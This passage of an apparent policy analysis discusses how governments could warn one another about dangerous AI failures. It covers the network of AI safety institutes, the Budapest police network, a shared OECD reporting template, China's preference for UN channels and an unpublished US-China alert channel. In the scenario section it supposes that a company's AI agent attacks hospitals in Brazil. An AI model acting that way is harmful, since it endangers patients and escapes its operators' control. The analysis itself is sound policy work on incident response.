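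| Budapest network | Police and prosecutors in 81 countries, available at all hours | China, and cases in which nobody has committed a crime |

Nine countries and the European Union launched the network of AI institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Counting all 27 EU members, it covered 35 countries, or 18 per cent of the UN's membership. The institutes' staff understand the subject and know one another from joint tests, so they could probably explain a new flaw to a foreign colleague within hours, but they generally cannot give orders to companies. The Asia Society reports that American officials, including CAISI's, have not seriously engaged with China's AI safety specialists, even when both attended the same summits.

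Elmgren and Koh suggest using the OECD's Common Reporting Framework as one basis for a shared template. A shared template would help a Brazilian and a Korean official describe the same incident in the same terms, but each country would still need someone to send and read the reports.

China would probably prefer the UN. According to the Asia Society, Beijing tries to route AI governance through UN bodies and through institutions it leads, including a proposed World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. The United States might not trust an alert service run from there. Many governments have joined the UN's cyber directory, but that is a smaller commitment than telling 192 other governments about a dangerous failure at home.

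Wider membership also makes it riskier to explain how someone could defeat a model's safeguards. Two governments might share details with each other that neither would send to a hundred governments, but a large network could still carry a short alert that leaves out the method.

### How another country would be warned

If an American company's AI agent started attacking hospitals and the first victims were in Brazil, nothing in the September agreement would require the US government to tell Brazil. Brazil's police could use the Budapest network to ask for the company's logs, but only after someone in Brazil had noticed the attack and a prosecutor or police officer had identified an offence. CAISI's staff could warn Brazil voluntarily if they knew whom to call, but Brazil was not among the founders of the institutes' network. The company might contact the hospitals directly if it could identify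 them.

Suppose the model is Chinese and China alerts the United States through the new channel. American officials would know that the same model threatened Brazilian hospitals, perhaps hours before anyone in Brazil did. The channel's confidentiality rules, which neither government has published, would determine whether they could pass the warning on. If those rules required China's consent, the American duty officer would have to ask for it while the attack continued.
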